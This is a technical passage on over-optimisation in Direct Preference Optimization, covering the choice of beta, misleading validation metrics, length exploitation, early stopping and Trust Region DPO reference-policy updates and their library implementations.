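Developers try to control drift mainly through β. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested five values of β on fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They trained both models with DPO on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The table's scores are win rates in per cent, corrected for answer length. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

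| β | Mistral-7B score | Mistral-7B ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B score | Tulu-2-7B ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best values of β, 0.01 and 0.02, are well below the 0.1 that earlier projects used for the same two models. But halving β from its best value made Tulu-2-7B worse than it was before DPO, and halving it again produced degenerate text. Liu and colleagues trace the instability to a small number of tokens whose probabilities change enormously. An average log-probability change of −10, for example, makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The KL constraint applies to whole responses and does not prevent such extreme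 changes in single tokens.

The best β also depends on the task. *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to stop Gemma-3-12B from producing 1,000 overused expressions. At β = 1, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but it suppressed only 74.7% of the unwanted expressions. At β = 0.3 and below, quality was markedly lower.

A lower β does not always mean more drift, either. Lowering β keeps a pair's weight from fading, but β also multiplies the whole gradient, so every step shrinks. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out the combined effect by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once β·σ(−β·m) falls below some threshold c. Solving for the relative margin at that point gives

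m = (1/β)·log(β/c − 1)

If β is below 2c, the gradient starts below the threshold c and the policy hardly moves. The final margin is largest when β is about 4.6c and shrinks at higher values. A sweep on Qwen3-4B followed this pattern. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while at β = 0.0005 the policy stayed close to the reference. These runs used plain gradient descent. Optimisers that rescale each step, such as AdamW, partly hide the effect, so it appears only at very small β.

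### Why the loss and the ranking accuracy miss the decline

Developers usually monitor a training run by its loss on held-out pairs and by the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between this accuracy and the win rate under DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss did not predict the win rate any better than the accuracy did.

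Both measures use only recorded responses, so they don't show when probability moves to other text. The win rate, however, depends on what the policy writes. In the table above, ranking accuracy is highest at β = 0.005, where Mistral-7B has its lowest score after DPO and Tulu-2-7B produces degenerate text. Mistral-7B's implicit reward is also most accurate at that setting, at 76.6%.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a further reason, based on a token-by-token view of DPO. In this view, the model's score for each possible next token estimates how good the rest of the response will be. The value of a partly written response is then a soft maximum of these scores over all possible next tokens, including tokens that never appear at that point in the data. A lower β brings the soft maximum closer to a true maximum, which favours any tokens the model overrates. The policy may therefore rank the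 responses in the data well and still write poor ones.

Losses from runs with different β aren't comparable, because the DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the relative margin m. A relative margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and one of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31, although the first policy has moved twice as far on that pair. Kruzhilov did two such runs on UltraFeedback, halving the learning rate when doubling β. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points.

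Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of validation loss as a guide to output quality in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and values of β, and rated each choice of settings on a scale from 0 for the best in the grid to 1 for the worst. The run with the lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average on chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it was the worst run in the grid. Even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and overall quality ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model.

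### Length exploitation

People and judge models often prefer longer answers, so length is an easy feature for a policy to exploit. According to Rafailov and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2024) showed that responses keep getting longer during DPO training, while the win rate stops improving after a certain point. Liu and colleagues found part of the mechanism in Mistral-7B. Among reasonably common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which the model produces to finish its answer, had the largest drop in probability. The drop was larger at lower β, and answers generally became longer. At β = 0.01, they were on average 75% longer than before DPO.

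Rafailov and colleagues tested how much the implicit reward depends on length. They had each model respond to held-out prompts, then fitted a straight line relating log(π/π_ref) to the number of tokens. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and more for policies that had stayed close to the reference. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little room to drift, relies on the simplest features in the data.

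Correcting for length does not remove over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues used Park and colleagues' length correction to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the quality curve changed shape but still rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Shi and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the length of a model's outputs and the likelihood it assigned to chosen responses, at 7 or 35 billion parameters. Length is therefore only one of the features a policy can exploit.

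### When to stop training

If quality peaks partway through a run, the obvious remedy is to stop there, but developers need a signal that the peak has passed. Validation loss is a poor signal, even within a single run. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the one with the highest win rate, and that better win rates went with a higher loss. Developers can still pause to sample from a checkpoint and judge the results, as Rafailov and colleagues did, so Barla, Nevali and colleagues go too far when they conclude that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor the quality of generated text during training. These evaluations do take extra compute. Mahadik and colleagues used 3,395 GPU-hours for evaluation,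 with eleven benchmarks and two judges, against 8,454 for training.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that are easier to check: a fall in the entropy or in the total probability of the top ten tokens. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy often began to fall at about the same point as the win probability. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising while quality declined and only the total probability fell, so a developer would have to monitor both. The variety of phrases across outputs was not a useful warning sign because it kept increasing after the entropy had begun to fall. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping once the entropy falls below a set threshold, but the right threshold for a new model is unknown, and their evidence comes from two models by the same company.

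Another possible signal for choosing a checkpoint is the implicit reward of the chosen response, which is negative when the policy makes that response less likely than the reference does. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks that require a model to call software tools. Whether this reward stayed positive predicted good checkpoints better than the margin or the accuracy did. Requiring a positive reward makes sense when a task has a correct action that the policy must keep likely. It would be far too strict for a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses, because their probability normally falls while the win rate is still rising.

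Short trial runs can also narrow the choice of settings. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of configurations after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 for the smallest model and 0.63 for the largest. Early rankings are useful for discarding bad settings, but they do not show when to stop the best run.

### Results on newer models

The rise and fall also appears in more recent models. Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-34B with DPO on UltraFeedback. For every model, the win rate against the initial reference rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Larger Pythia models had resisted over-optimisation better, but even Yi-34B over-optimised. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs and found DPO prone to over-optimisation from the second epoch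 onwards.

In both studies the decline came much later than in the Pythia runs, where it came after a quarter of an epoch. Both used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and this may have delayed the decline by slowing the drift. The learning rates, datasets and values of β also differed, so the timing of the peak in one study is a poor guide to its timing in another.

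*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) again plotted win rates on a summarisation task against √KL and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the results. At β = 0.01, all but one of the earlier methods it compared over-optimised, including methods designed to restrain the policy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which also tests TR-DPO, describes curves that rise and then fall as common among methods of this kind.

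The Qwen3 experiments by Mahadik and colleagues give a more mixed picture. Mahadik and colleagues did not plot quality against KL divergence, so their results show how much the settings matter but not the rise and fall in quality. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best configuration would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst ones were inferior to the model before DPO. Yet the best overall setting at every size used β = 0.01, the lowest value tested, so a weak constraint was not harmful in itself. An even lower β might have done better.

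When Mahadik and colleagues replaced the training data with UltraFeedback, the settings that had been best for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models became the worst of the nine they compared. They trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### What a judge's win rate can show

With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In the invented example above, the win rate varies by less than half of that between 4 and 16 nats. A single run can therefore show a large decline but cannot locate the peak. The evidence for the rise and fall is strong because the same pattern appears across many runs, losses and models.

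A win rate also depends on what the model's outputs are compared against. Rafailov and colleagues compared them against human-written summaries, Barla and colleagues against outputs from the initial reference policy, and Liu and colleagues against GPT-4's answers. A model that scores 16% in one study may be better than one that scores 60% in another, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared across studies.

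Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judge models are inconsistent and biased towards their own outputs. The study's main measure, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, has a rank correlation of 0.98 with human users' votes on Chatbot Arena. However, that correlation is across different chatbots, and checkpoints from a single run may differ in subtler ways. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank the same nine configurations. The rankings correlated at 0.90 or more for every trained model with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for the smallest, possibly because its outputs were too similar to tell apart. The two judges could also agree because they share a bias.

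Such biases cast more doubt on the rise in quality than on the fall. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback's preference pairs, so a policy trained on those pairs may do well under a GPT-4 judge partly because it has learned to produce what GPT-4 scores highly. The same bias can't easily explain why the win rate later drops. If a judge favours long answers and the answers are getting longer, the win rate will tend to understate the decline in quality.

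A model's win rate in chat is a poor guide to its other abilities. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the learning rate that gave the best results on tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following was five times the one that gave the best chat results. Quality also declines on tasks with known answers, which need no judge. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) used DPO to train Mistral-Nemo to detect polarising text and scored it against existing labels with macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that counts every class equally. Training on 260 pairs gave a score of 0.80 after two epochs and 0.65 after ten. In a separate sweep on 299 pairs at two epochs, nine values of β from 0.1 to 0.5 gave scores between 0.807 and 0.814, so the length of training mattered far more than β within that range.

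## Soft and hard updates of the reference policy

Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), which Gorbatovski and colleagues published in April 2024, keeps the DPO loss but updates the reference policy with newer weights during training. They give the example of a developer who trains on one preference dataset and later collects a second. Standard DPO uses the original supervised model as the reference in both rounds, although the policy from the first round may be a better reference for the second.

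The update rules resemble those for target networks in value-based reinforcement learning. There, one network learns to predict how good each action is, and a slower-moving copy of it, the target network, supplies the training targets. The name comes from trust-region optimisation, which requires each new policy to stay within a set KL divergence of the previous one.

### The algorithm

Training begins with two copies of the supervised fine-tuned model, one serving as the policy and the other as the reference. Each training step then has five parts:

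1. Draw a batch of preference pairs.
2. Run the policy on the chosen and rejected responses to get their log-probabilities, and run the reference on the same responses without tracking gradients.
3. Compute each pair's relative margin and the DPO loss.
4. Update the policy's weights with the gradient of the loss.
5. Update the reference's weights, if the schedule calls for it.

Only the last part is new. Gorbatovski and colleagues give two rules for it. With θ for the policy's weights and θ_ref for the reference's, the soft update is

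θ_ref ← α·θ + (1 − α)·θ_ref

where the mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. The hard update copies the policy outright, once every τ steps:

θ_ref ← θ

Neither update rule passes a gradient to the reference. If one did, the optimiser would lower the loss partly by making the reference worse at ranking the pair, because the loss depends only on the difference between the policy's margin and the reference's. Updating the reference also leaves the policy's weights, the optimiser's state and the learning-rate schedule unchanged, so a hard update differs from stopping and starting a second DPO run.

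With α = 0, or with τ longer than the run, the reference never changes and TR-DPO is ordinary DPO. Setting α = 1 or τ = 1 copies the policy into the reference after every step. The two are then identical each time the trainer computes the loss, so every relative margin is zero, every pair keeps its initial weight of ½, and the loss stays at log 2 (about 0.69) however good or bad the policy becomes. Gorbatovski and colleagues found training unstable close to this limit. With α = 0.9, or with τ between 2 and 16, their Pythia models moved far from the initial reference and began repeating words.

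The April 2024 paper tested only DPO and left other losses to future work. The ICLR 2025 version adds TR-IPO and TR-KTO, which apply the same two update rules to IPO and KTO. The rules can apply to any loss that compares the policy with a reference. In TR-IPO, the target for the relative margin stays at 1/(2β), but the trainer measures the margin from the current reference. At β = 0.01, the value Gorbatovski and colleagues used for the Pythia models, the target is 50 nats. After a hard update, the margin is again zero, 50 nats short of the target. In TR-KTO, both the log-ratio of a response and the average log-ratio z₀ use the current reference, so a hard update sets both to zero.

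### Averaging the weights of two networks

The soft update averages weights, not probabilities, and averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a useless network. The internal units of a network have no fixed order, so swapping two units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks with different random starting points can therefore learn the same two features but store them in opposite units. In their average, each of those units would respond half to one feature and half to the other.

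The policy and the reference start from identical weights, so each unit initially has the same role in both models. Preference training at a learning rate of one millionth, as in these experiments, is unlikely to rearrange those roles. Gorbatovski and colleagues justify the soft update by this common origin, citing Rofin and colleagues (2022), who studied interpolation between fine-tuned language models, and Ilharco and colleagues (2023), who edited models by doing arithmetic on their weights.

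If the policy's and reference's weights are close enough, log-probabilities change almost linearly along the line between them, so a soft update gives a response a log-probability of roughly α times the policy's plus (1 − α) times the old reference's. The pair in the earlier example had a policy margin of 13 and a reference margin of −2, for a relative margin of 15. A soft update with α = 0.6 raises the reference margin to about 0.6·13 + 0.4·(−2) = 7, which reduces the relative margin to 6. A hard update raises the reference margin to 13, which reduces the relative margin to zero. The linear estimate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference, so it is safest when updates are frequent. A hard update doesn't need this approximation because it copies a network that already works.

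### How often the reference changes

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one epoch, with 128 pairs per batch, on each of three preference datasets: HH, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (160,800 training pairs); the Reddit TL;DR summaries (73,396 after removing duplicates); and UltraFeedback (61,135). The number of training steps is the number of pairs divided by 128, and the number of hard updates is the number of steps divided by τ.

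| τ | HH (about 1,256 steps) | TL;DR (about 573 steps) | UltraFeedback (about 478 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 78 | 35 | 29 |
| 32 | 39 | 17 | 14 |
| 64 | 19 | 8 | 7 |
| 128 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 256 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 512 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues call τ = 512 a reasonable baseline for general tasks. This setting updates the reference twice during the HH run but only once during the TL;DR run, at step 512, with about 61 steps left. Little training then remains for the new reference to affect, because the learning rate rises over the first 100 steps and declines linearly afterwards. If it declines to zero, as such schedules usually do, the steps after the update account for only about 1.4% of the sum of all learning rates in the TL;DR run, compared with about 38% for the steps after the first update on HH. Any large difference between DPO and TR-DPO on TL;DR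 at τ = 512 is therefore hard to attribute to the update.

They also ran τ = 1,024 on TL;DR. This update interval is longer than the run, so the result is an ordinary DPO model, and its score against the DPO baseline shows how much two such models can differ by chance.

The intervals tested for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback ranged from 16 to 256 steps between reference updates. With τ = 32, one of the better settings, the reference policy changes 14 times, and the last change comes 30 steps before training ends.

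The number of pairs between updates depends on the batch size as well as the interval τ, which is counted in steps. By default, Hugging Face's trainer runs for three epochs with 8 pairs per GPU. On UltraFeedback, τ = 512 then gives 44 updates on one GPU but only 5 on eight, because eight GPUs process eight times as many pairs per step. A developer who wants to reproduce a published setting should match the number of updates per epoch, or the number of pairs between updates, instead of copying τ.

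### How far the reference trails the policy

With a soft update at every step, the reference follows the policy at a distance that depends on α. Suppose the policy's weights move in a straight line at a constant speed, and let g be the gap between policy and reference just after an update, measured in steps of policy movement. The next training step widens the gap to g + 1, and the update closes a fraction α of it. Once the gap has settled,

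g = (1 − α)·(g + 1)

g = (1 − α)/α

The reference in this scheme is a weighted average of the current and past policies. At α = 0.6, the current policy has 60% of the weight, the previous one 24% and the one before that 9.6%. The gap between the policy and the reference quickly settles at 0.67 steps, with values of 0.40, 0.56 and 0.62 after the first three updates. At α = 0.1 the gap is 9 steps, and at α = 0.01 it would be 99.

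After a hard update, the gap between the policy and the reference grows from zero to τ − 1 steps before the next update, so it averages (τ − 1)/2 steps. The average is 7.5 steps for τ = 16 and 255.5 steps for τ = 512. A soft update with α = 0.6 at every step has the same average gap as a hard update about every 2.3 steps.

Real policies do not move at a constant speed, and the declining learning rate shortens the gap late in training. But these effects are far too small to explain the difference between two-thirds of a step and 255 steps. Gorbatovski and colleagues recommend the two settings, α = 0.6 and τ = 512, together.

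### Which schedule produced the results

Both versions of the paper state that the soft update takes place at every training step. The most widely available implementation, in Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, instead mixes the policy into the reference once every `ref_model_sync_steps` steps, with a weight of `ref_model_mixup_alpha`. This feature is off by default, and developers turn it on with the `sync_ref_model` setting. An earlier edition of the *TRL documentation* attributes this schedule to the TR-DPO paper.

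TRL merges the two rules into one. Setting the mixing weight α to 1 gives the hard update, and setting the interval τ to 1 gives the soft update as the paper describes it. The defaults, α = 0.6 and τ = 512, are both values the paper recommends, but together they match neither rule. The reference changes as rarely as under the hard update but moves only 60% of the way to the policy each time. If the policy moved at a constant speed through the 1,256 steps of HH, the reference would end the run where the policy had been at about step 737. With a full copy every 512 steps, it would end where the policy had been at step 1,024.

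Other libraries can also update the reference policy at intervals. EasyDeL has the same two settings, and its defaults of 0.9 and 64 are close to a hard update every 64 steps. PaddlePaddle's language-model suite has only the interval setting, and by default it never updates the reference policy.

The published measurements are hard to reconcile with soft updates at every step. The table compares the drift that Gorbatovski and colleagues measured for Pythia 2.8B on HH with the average gap that each setting would produce under such updates.

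| Setting | Average gap in steps | KL divergence from the initial reference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | reference never moves | 0.084 |
| α = 0.1 | 9 | 0.099 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.218 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.406 |
| τ = 512 | 255.5 | 0.191 |
| τ = 256 | 127.5 | 0.257 |
| τ = 64 | 31.5 | 0.492 |

Among the hard updates, a smaller gap goes with more drift, but the soft updates don't seem to fit this pattern. α = 0.1 barely drifted more than DPO, although its reference follows the policy more closely than that of τ = 64, so it should have drifted more than τ = 64. Similarly, α = 0.6 was one of the best settings, although it should have behaved like a hard update every two or three steps, which is in the range that made the Pythia models repeat words.

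The later experiments on Llama-3-8B have the same problem. If mixing happened at every step, α = 0.1 and τ = 16 would give similar average gaps of 9 and 7.5 steps. But on AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues report length-corrected win rates of 17.2% for α = 0.1 and 26.4% for τ = 16, compared with 18.2% for DPO.

TRL's default interval of 512 steps doesn't fit the results either. It is longer than an epoch of UltraFeedback at this batch size, so the reference would never have been updated and every value of α would have produced an ordinary DPO model. But the model trained with α = 0.8 reached 27.3%. On HH, mixing in 80% of the policy every 512 steps moves the reference less than a full copy at the same steps, yet the model trained with α = 0.8 drifted twice as far as the one trained with τ = 512.

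Mixing at some shorter interval would explain why low values of α resemble DPO and high ones resemble frequent hard updates. Neither version of the paper mentions such an interval, and the published text is not enough to determine which schedule produced the soft-update results. That would require the configuration of the original runs. Without it, developers cannot safely reuse α = 0.6, which keeps the reference less than one step behind the policy if the update is applied at every step, but may have no effect in a short run with TRL's default interval.

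### Time and memory

TR-DPO adds no forward or backward passes to a run that already evaluates the reference policy on every batch. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much training time it adds over one epoch on UltraFeedback.

| Base method | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.99% | 2.87% |
| IPO | 6.93% | 3.32% |
| KTO | 7.44% | 3.65% |

The runs took between 3 and 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so an extra 4% is at most about half an hour. Runs with soft updates took longer than runs with hard ones in all three cases, as one would expect if soft updates happened more often. This is some evidence for the paper's own description of the schedule.

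The larger drawback is memory use. A frozen reference's log-probabilities do not change during training, so a developer can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and remove the reference model from memory. For UltraFeedback, that means storing about 122,000 numbers instead of keeping a second 8-billion-parameter model in memory, which takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The stored numbers become wrong as soon as the reference changes, and Hugging Face's trainer does not allow precomputation together with sync_ref_model. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the peak memory use of their methods as comparable to that of standard training, but they compare against training without precomputation.

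In principle, hard updates could avoid most of this overhead. Just after a hard update, the reference and the policy are the same network. The trainer could therefore run the policy on all the pairs it will use before the next update, store their log-probabilities and do without a second model. At τ = 512 and 128 pairs per batch, it would have to store values for 65,536 pairs. The data order would have to be fixed in advance, but the total number of forward passes would be about the same. This method would not work for soft updates at every step, because the reference would change before the next batch.

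Each update takes some extra work when a large model's weights are split across several GPUs. Hugging Face's code first gathers the weights of both models, and a single process then mixes them.

Low-rank adaptation raises a different problem, because it can leave no separate reference model to overwrite. The original weights stay frozen, so the trainer can obtain the reference by leaving out the added weights, called the adapter. Changing the shared weights would change the policy too. Hugging Face's trainer therefore does not support sync_ref_model for adapter training without a standalone reference model, and developers who use adapters because they cannot fit two full models on their hardware cannot use TRL's current version of TR-DPO. A trainer could keep a second, older copy of the adapter as the reference, which would need little extra memory.

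### A bias-corrected moving average

A soft update at every step makes the reference policy an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. This average smooths out the noise of individual steps, but it lags behind the policy because it retains some of the older weights. Adam Block and Cyril Zhang's bias-corrected exponential moving average (BEMA), from 2025, is a general method for averaging a model's weights during training that corrects for this lag. Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model* describes an experimental option that uses the BEMA weights as the reference policy in DPO.

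With θ_0 for the weights at the start, θ_t for the policy's weights at step t and A_t for the moving average, the rule is

A_t = (1 − b_t)·A_(t−1) + b_t·θ_t

θ_ref = A_t + c_t·(θ_t − θ_0)

The correction adds a fraction c_t of the policy's whole movement since the start of training. By default, b_t = (10 + t)^(−0.5) and c_t = (10 + t)^(−0.2). Both shrink during training, so later policies change the average less and the correction weakens.

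By default, TRL updates both the average and the reference every 400 steps, and nearly all of the reference's movement comes from the correction. At step 400, b_t is about 0.05 and c_t about 0.30. If the average starts at θ_0, it has moved 5% of the way from θ_0 to the policy, and the correction adds another 30%, so the new reference lies about 35% of the way. If the policy moves in a straight line at a constant speed, the reference lies 32% of the way at step 800 and 31% at step 1,200.

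With these defaults, the BEMA reference therefore stays about a third of the way along, and the gap between it and the policy keeps widening. Under TR-DPO's soft update, the gap settles at a fixed number of steps. In one epoch of UltraFeedback at a batch size of 128, the BEMA reference would change only once, 78 steps before the end. BEMA also has to store the starting weights and the moving average in addition to the policy and the reference. TRL keeps these two extra sets of weights in main memory by default to avoid running out of GPU memory.

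Setting the exponent in c_t, which TRL calls bias_power, to zero applies the correction at full strength, because any positive number to the power zero is 1. The reference then ends up beyond the policy, at θ_t + (A_t − θ_0). The page on the reference-model option wrongly advises using zero to turn the correction off. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* explains the exponent correctly and gives 8.0 as an example of a value large enough to make the correction vanish.

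## What moving the reference does to training, and what it bounds

A hard update does not change the policy's weights, so it can affect training only through later gradients. For each pair, those gradients depend on the reference only through the relative margin m, which the update sets to zero.

### The reset of the gradient weight

With every relative margin at zero, every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5, as at the start of training. The pair in the earlier example had a relative margin of 15 nats at β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.18. The reference update raises its weight to 0.5, so the next training step weights that pair 2.7 times as heavily. A pair with a relative margin of −15 nats, on which the policy had moved the wrong way, drops from 0.82 to 0.5. The weights no longer distinguish the pairs that the policy has learned from those it still gets wrong.

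Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted the average weight during training at β = 0.05 and found that it was higher than under ordinary DPO when α was large or τ was short. The plot smooths the values over time, which hides the jump to ½ at each hard update.

The increase in gradient size affects training less than it would with plain gradient descent, because the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. With the paper's settings, that average covers roughly the last 20 steps. Once it reflects the larger gradients, an increase shared by all pairs hardly changes the step size. The lasting effect is that pairs the policy has already learned count as much as the others again.

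A hard update can also be written as a change to DPO with a frozen reference. Let M be a pair's margin relative to the initial reference, and M₀ the value of M at the last update. The loss is then

−log σ(β·(M − M₀))

so the update only subtracts a constant from each pair's margin. The three policies in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, which differed mainly in C's probability, therefore still have equal losses after any update of the reference. And if the policy has already drifted to (0.003, 0.001, 0.996) when the update comes, the reference takes on that distribution too. The KL penalty in the objective behind DPO would then favour staying there.

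At τ = 1 the reference drops out altogether. The gradient for every pair at every step is

−(β/2)·(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

This is a constant push of strength β/2. Its loss has no minimum, so the push never fades, however far apart the two responses are. It is also the DPO gradient without its weight, and Rafailov and colleagues saw language models degenerate when trained with that version. A soft update at every step comes close to the same limit. With α = 0.6, the reference trails the policy by two-thirds of a step, so if the margin grows by 0.03 nats per step, m settles at 0.02 and the weight stays within 0.001 of ½. In TR-IPO, the push at τ = 1 has strength 1/β, so a lower β makes it stronger.

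### The argument from curvature

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the benefit of resets by the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the policy's weights change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures this. With w for the pair's weight σ(−β·m), the Hessian of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β·w·∇²m + β²·w·(1 − w)·∇m∇mᵀ

As the relative margin grows, w approaches zero and the loss becomes flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that if training has already begun to lower the probabilities of the responses in the data, this flatness makes the decline hard to reverse. Replacing the reference restores the curvature and may let training leave the flat region.

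The difficulty is that the gradient, −β·w·∇m, contains the same factor w.

| β·m | w, which scales the gradient and the ∇²m term | w·(1 − w), which scales the ∇m∇mᵀ term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |

From β·m = 0 to β·m = 3, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 10.5 and the ∇m∇mᵀ term by only 5.5. Under plain gradient descent, a policy in this flat region moves more slowly in every direction, including the harmful one, so flattening cannot by itself explain why the probabilities of chosen responses keep falling. According to the condition Yuan and colleagues derived, w affects how fast a chosen response loses probability but not whether it does, so a reset would speed up the fall. Adam weakens both the hypothesis and this objection because it keeps step sizes similar as gradients shrink.

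Resetting the reference can still change the direction of training when there are many pairs, because it makes their weights equal again. If the pairs that would raise the probability of the chosen responses have lost more weight than the rest, the reset restores their influence. This may be a real benefit, but it comes from the balance between pairs and would not require any curvature to vanish. The plotted weights cannot show what causes over-optimisation, since they would rise after a reference update whatever the cause.

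IPO is a harder case for the hypothesis. With t = m − 1/(2β), its Hessian is

2·(t·∇²m + ∇m∇mᵀ)

In IPO's Hessian, the ∇²m term vanishes as the margin reaches its target, but the ∇m∇mᵀ term need not shrink. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect the overall curvature to fall. Yet IPO over-optimises too, so a vanishing Hessian cannot be necessary for over-optimisation. For KTO, they derive no Hessian and rely on experiments.

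If lost curvature were the cause, lowering β would help only at wide margins, because β also multiplies both terms of the Hessian. A lower β keeps β·m small and w near ½, which Gorbatovski and colleagues argue prevents the curvature from vanishing. But at a relative margin of 15 nats, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises w from 0.18 to 0.46 while reducing the coefficient of the ∇²m term, β·w, from 0.018 to 0.0046 and that of the ∇m∇mᵀ term, β²·w·(1 − w), from 0.0015 to 0.000025. The lower β gives the larger coefficient only above about 31 nats for the first term and 61 nats for the second. Resetting the reference at β = 0.1 restores the coefficients to 0.05 and 0.0025.

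This difference would fit their finding that lowering β is not enough to match the TR methods. But β·w is also the coefficient of the gradient, so the finding fits equally well with any explanation in which TR methods benefit from stronger gradients.

### A growing penalty as the obstacle

Research on reinforcement learning offers almost the opposite explanation, that resets help by removing a barrier to useful progress. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning. ProRL's developers reported that the KL penalty to a fixed reference can dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates, so they reset the reference periodically.

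The explanation does not carry over directly to DPO. In reinforcement learning, a separate penalty term pulls the policy back towards the reference, more strongly the further it has moved. In DPO, the gradient for a pair always points towards a larger margin, and a distant reference only makes it weaker. (IPO does pull back, but only once the margin has passed its target.) So for DPO, both explanations concern the same fading weights. They differ on what is lost as the weights fade. If useful learning is lost, resets should help for as long as the reward is reliable. But with a fixed set of preference pairs, quality can peak while the loss is still falling, and further movement in the same direction may then do harm.

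Huang and colleagues also prove that resets can help when the penalty never dominates. They measure a policy's coverage by the average number of samples it needs to produce one of the best responses, and construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six. Gradient ascent with a penalty to the base model can drive the probability of the best response almost to zero, even as the average reward rises. The best response then contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and the number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially with the required accuracy. A penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse would also stop the policy from reaching a high reward. Resets avoid this trade-off because each round can use a penalty strong enough to make it easy to solve, and the gains accumulate over rounds.

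The theory assumes known rewards and responses sampled from the current policy. It also requires each round to end very near its exact solution, because errors compound. With T rounds and a base model that needs C samples, the theorem allows an error of 1/(64·C·T²·log(eT)) nats per round, or about 0.000008 nats for C = 6 and T = 10. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the theorem's setting is far from a training run that replaces its reference after a few hundred steps, whether or not the round has converged.

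Rebel-OnPolicy, one of the paper's algorithms, looks much like TR-IPO because it fits relative margins with a squared loss and resets the reference every round. But its target for each pair is proportional to a known difference in reward, and it draws both responses from the current policy. The proof relies on those samples for coverage, whereas TR-IPO keeps the same pairs as the reference moves.

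### Why repeated rounds amount to a lower β

Suppose that training between two hard updates always reached the exact optimum of the penalised objective, with the same reward r in every round. The first round would give

π₁ ∝ π₀·exp(r/β)

where π₀ is the initial reference and ∝ means equal up to the normaliser. The next round uses π₁ as its reference, so

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) ∝ π₀·exp(2r/β)

and after k rounds

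π_k ∝ π₀·exp(k·r/β)

Suppose training runs for k rounds with the same reward and a coefficient of β, and each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. If every round is solved exactly, the final policy is also the optimum of a single round with the reference frozen at the initial policy and a coefficient of β/k. Huang and colleagues derive the same sequence of policies for exactly solved rounds.

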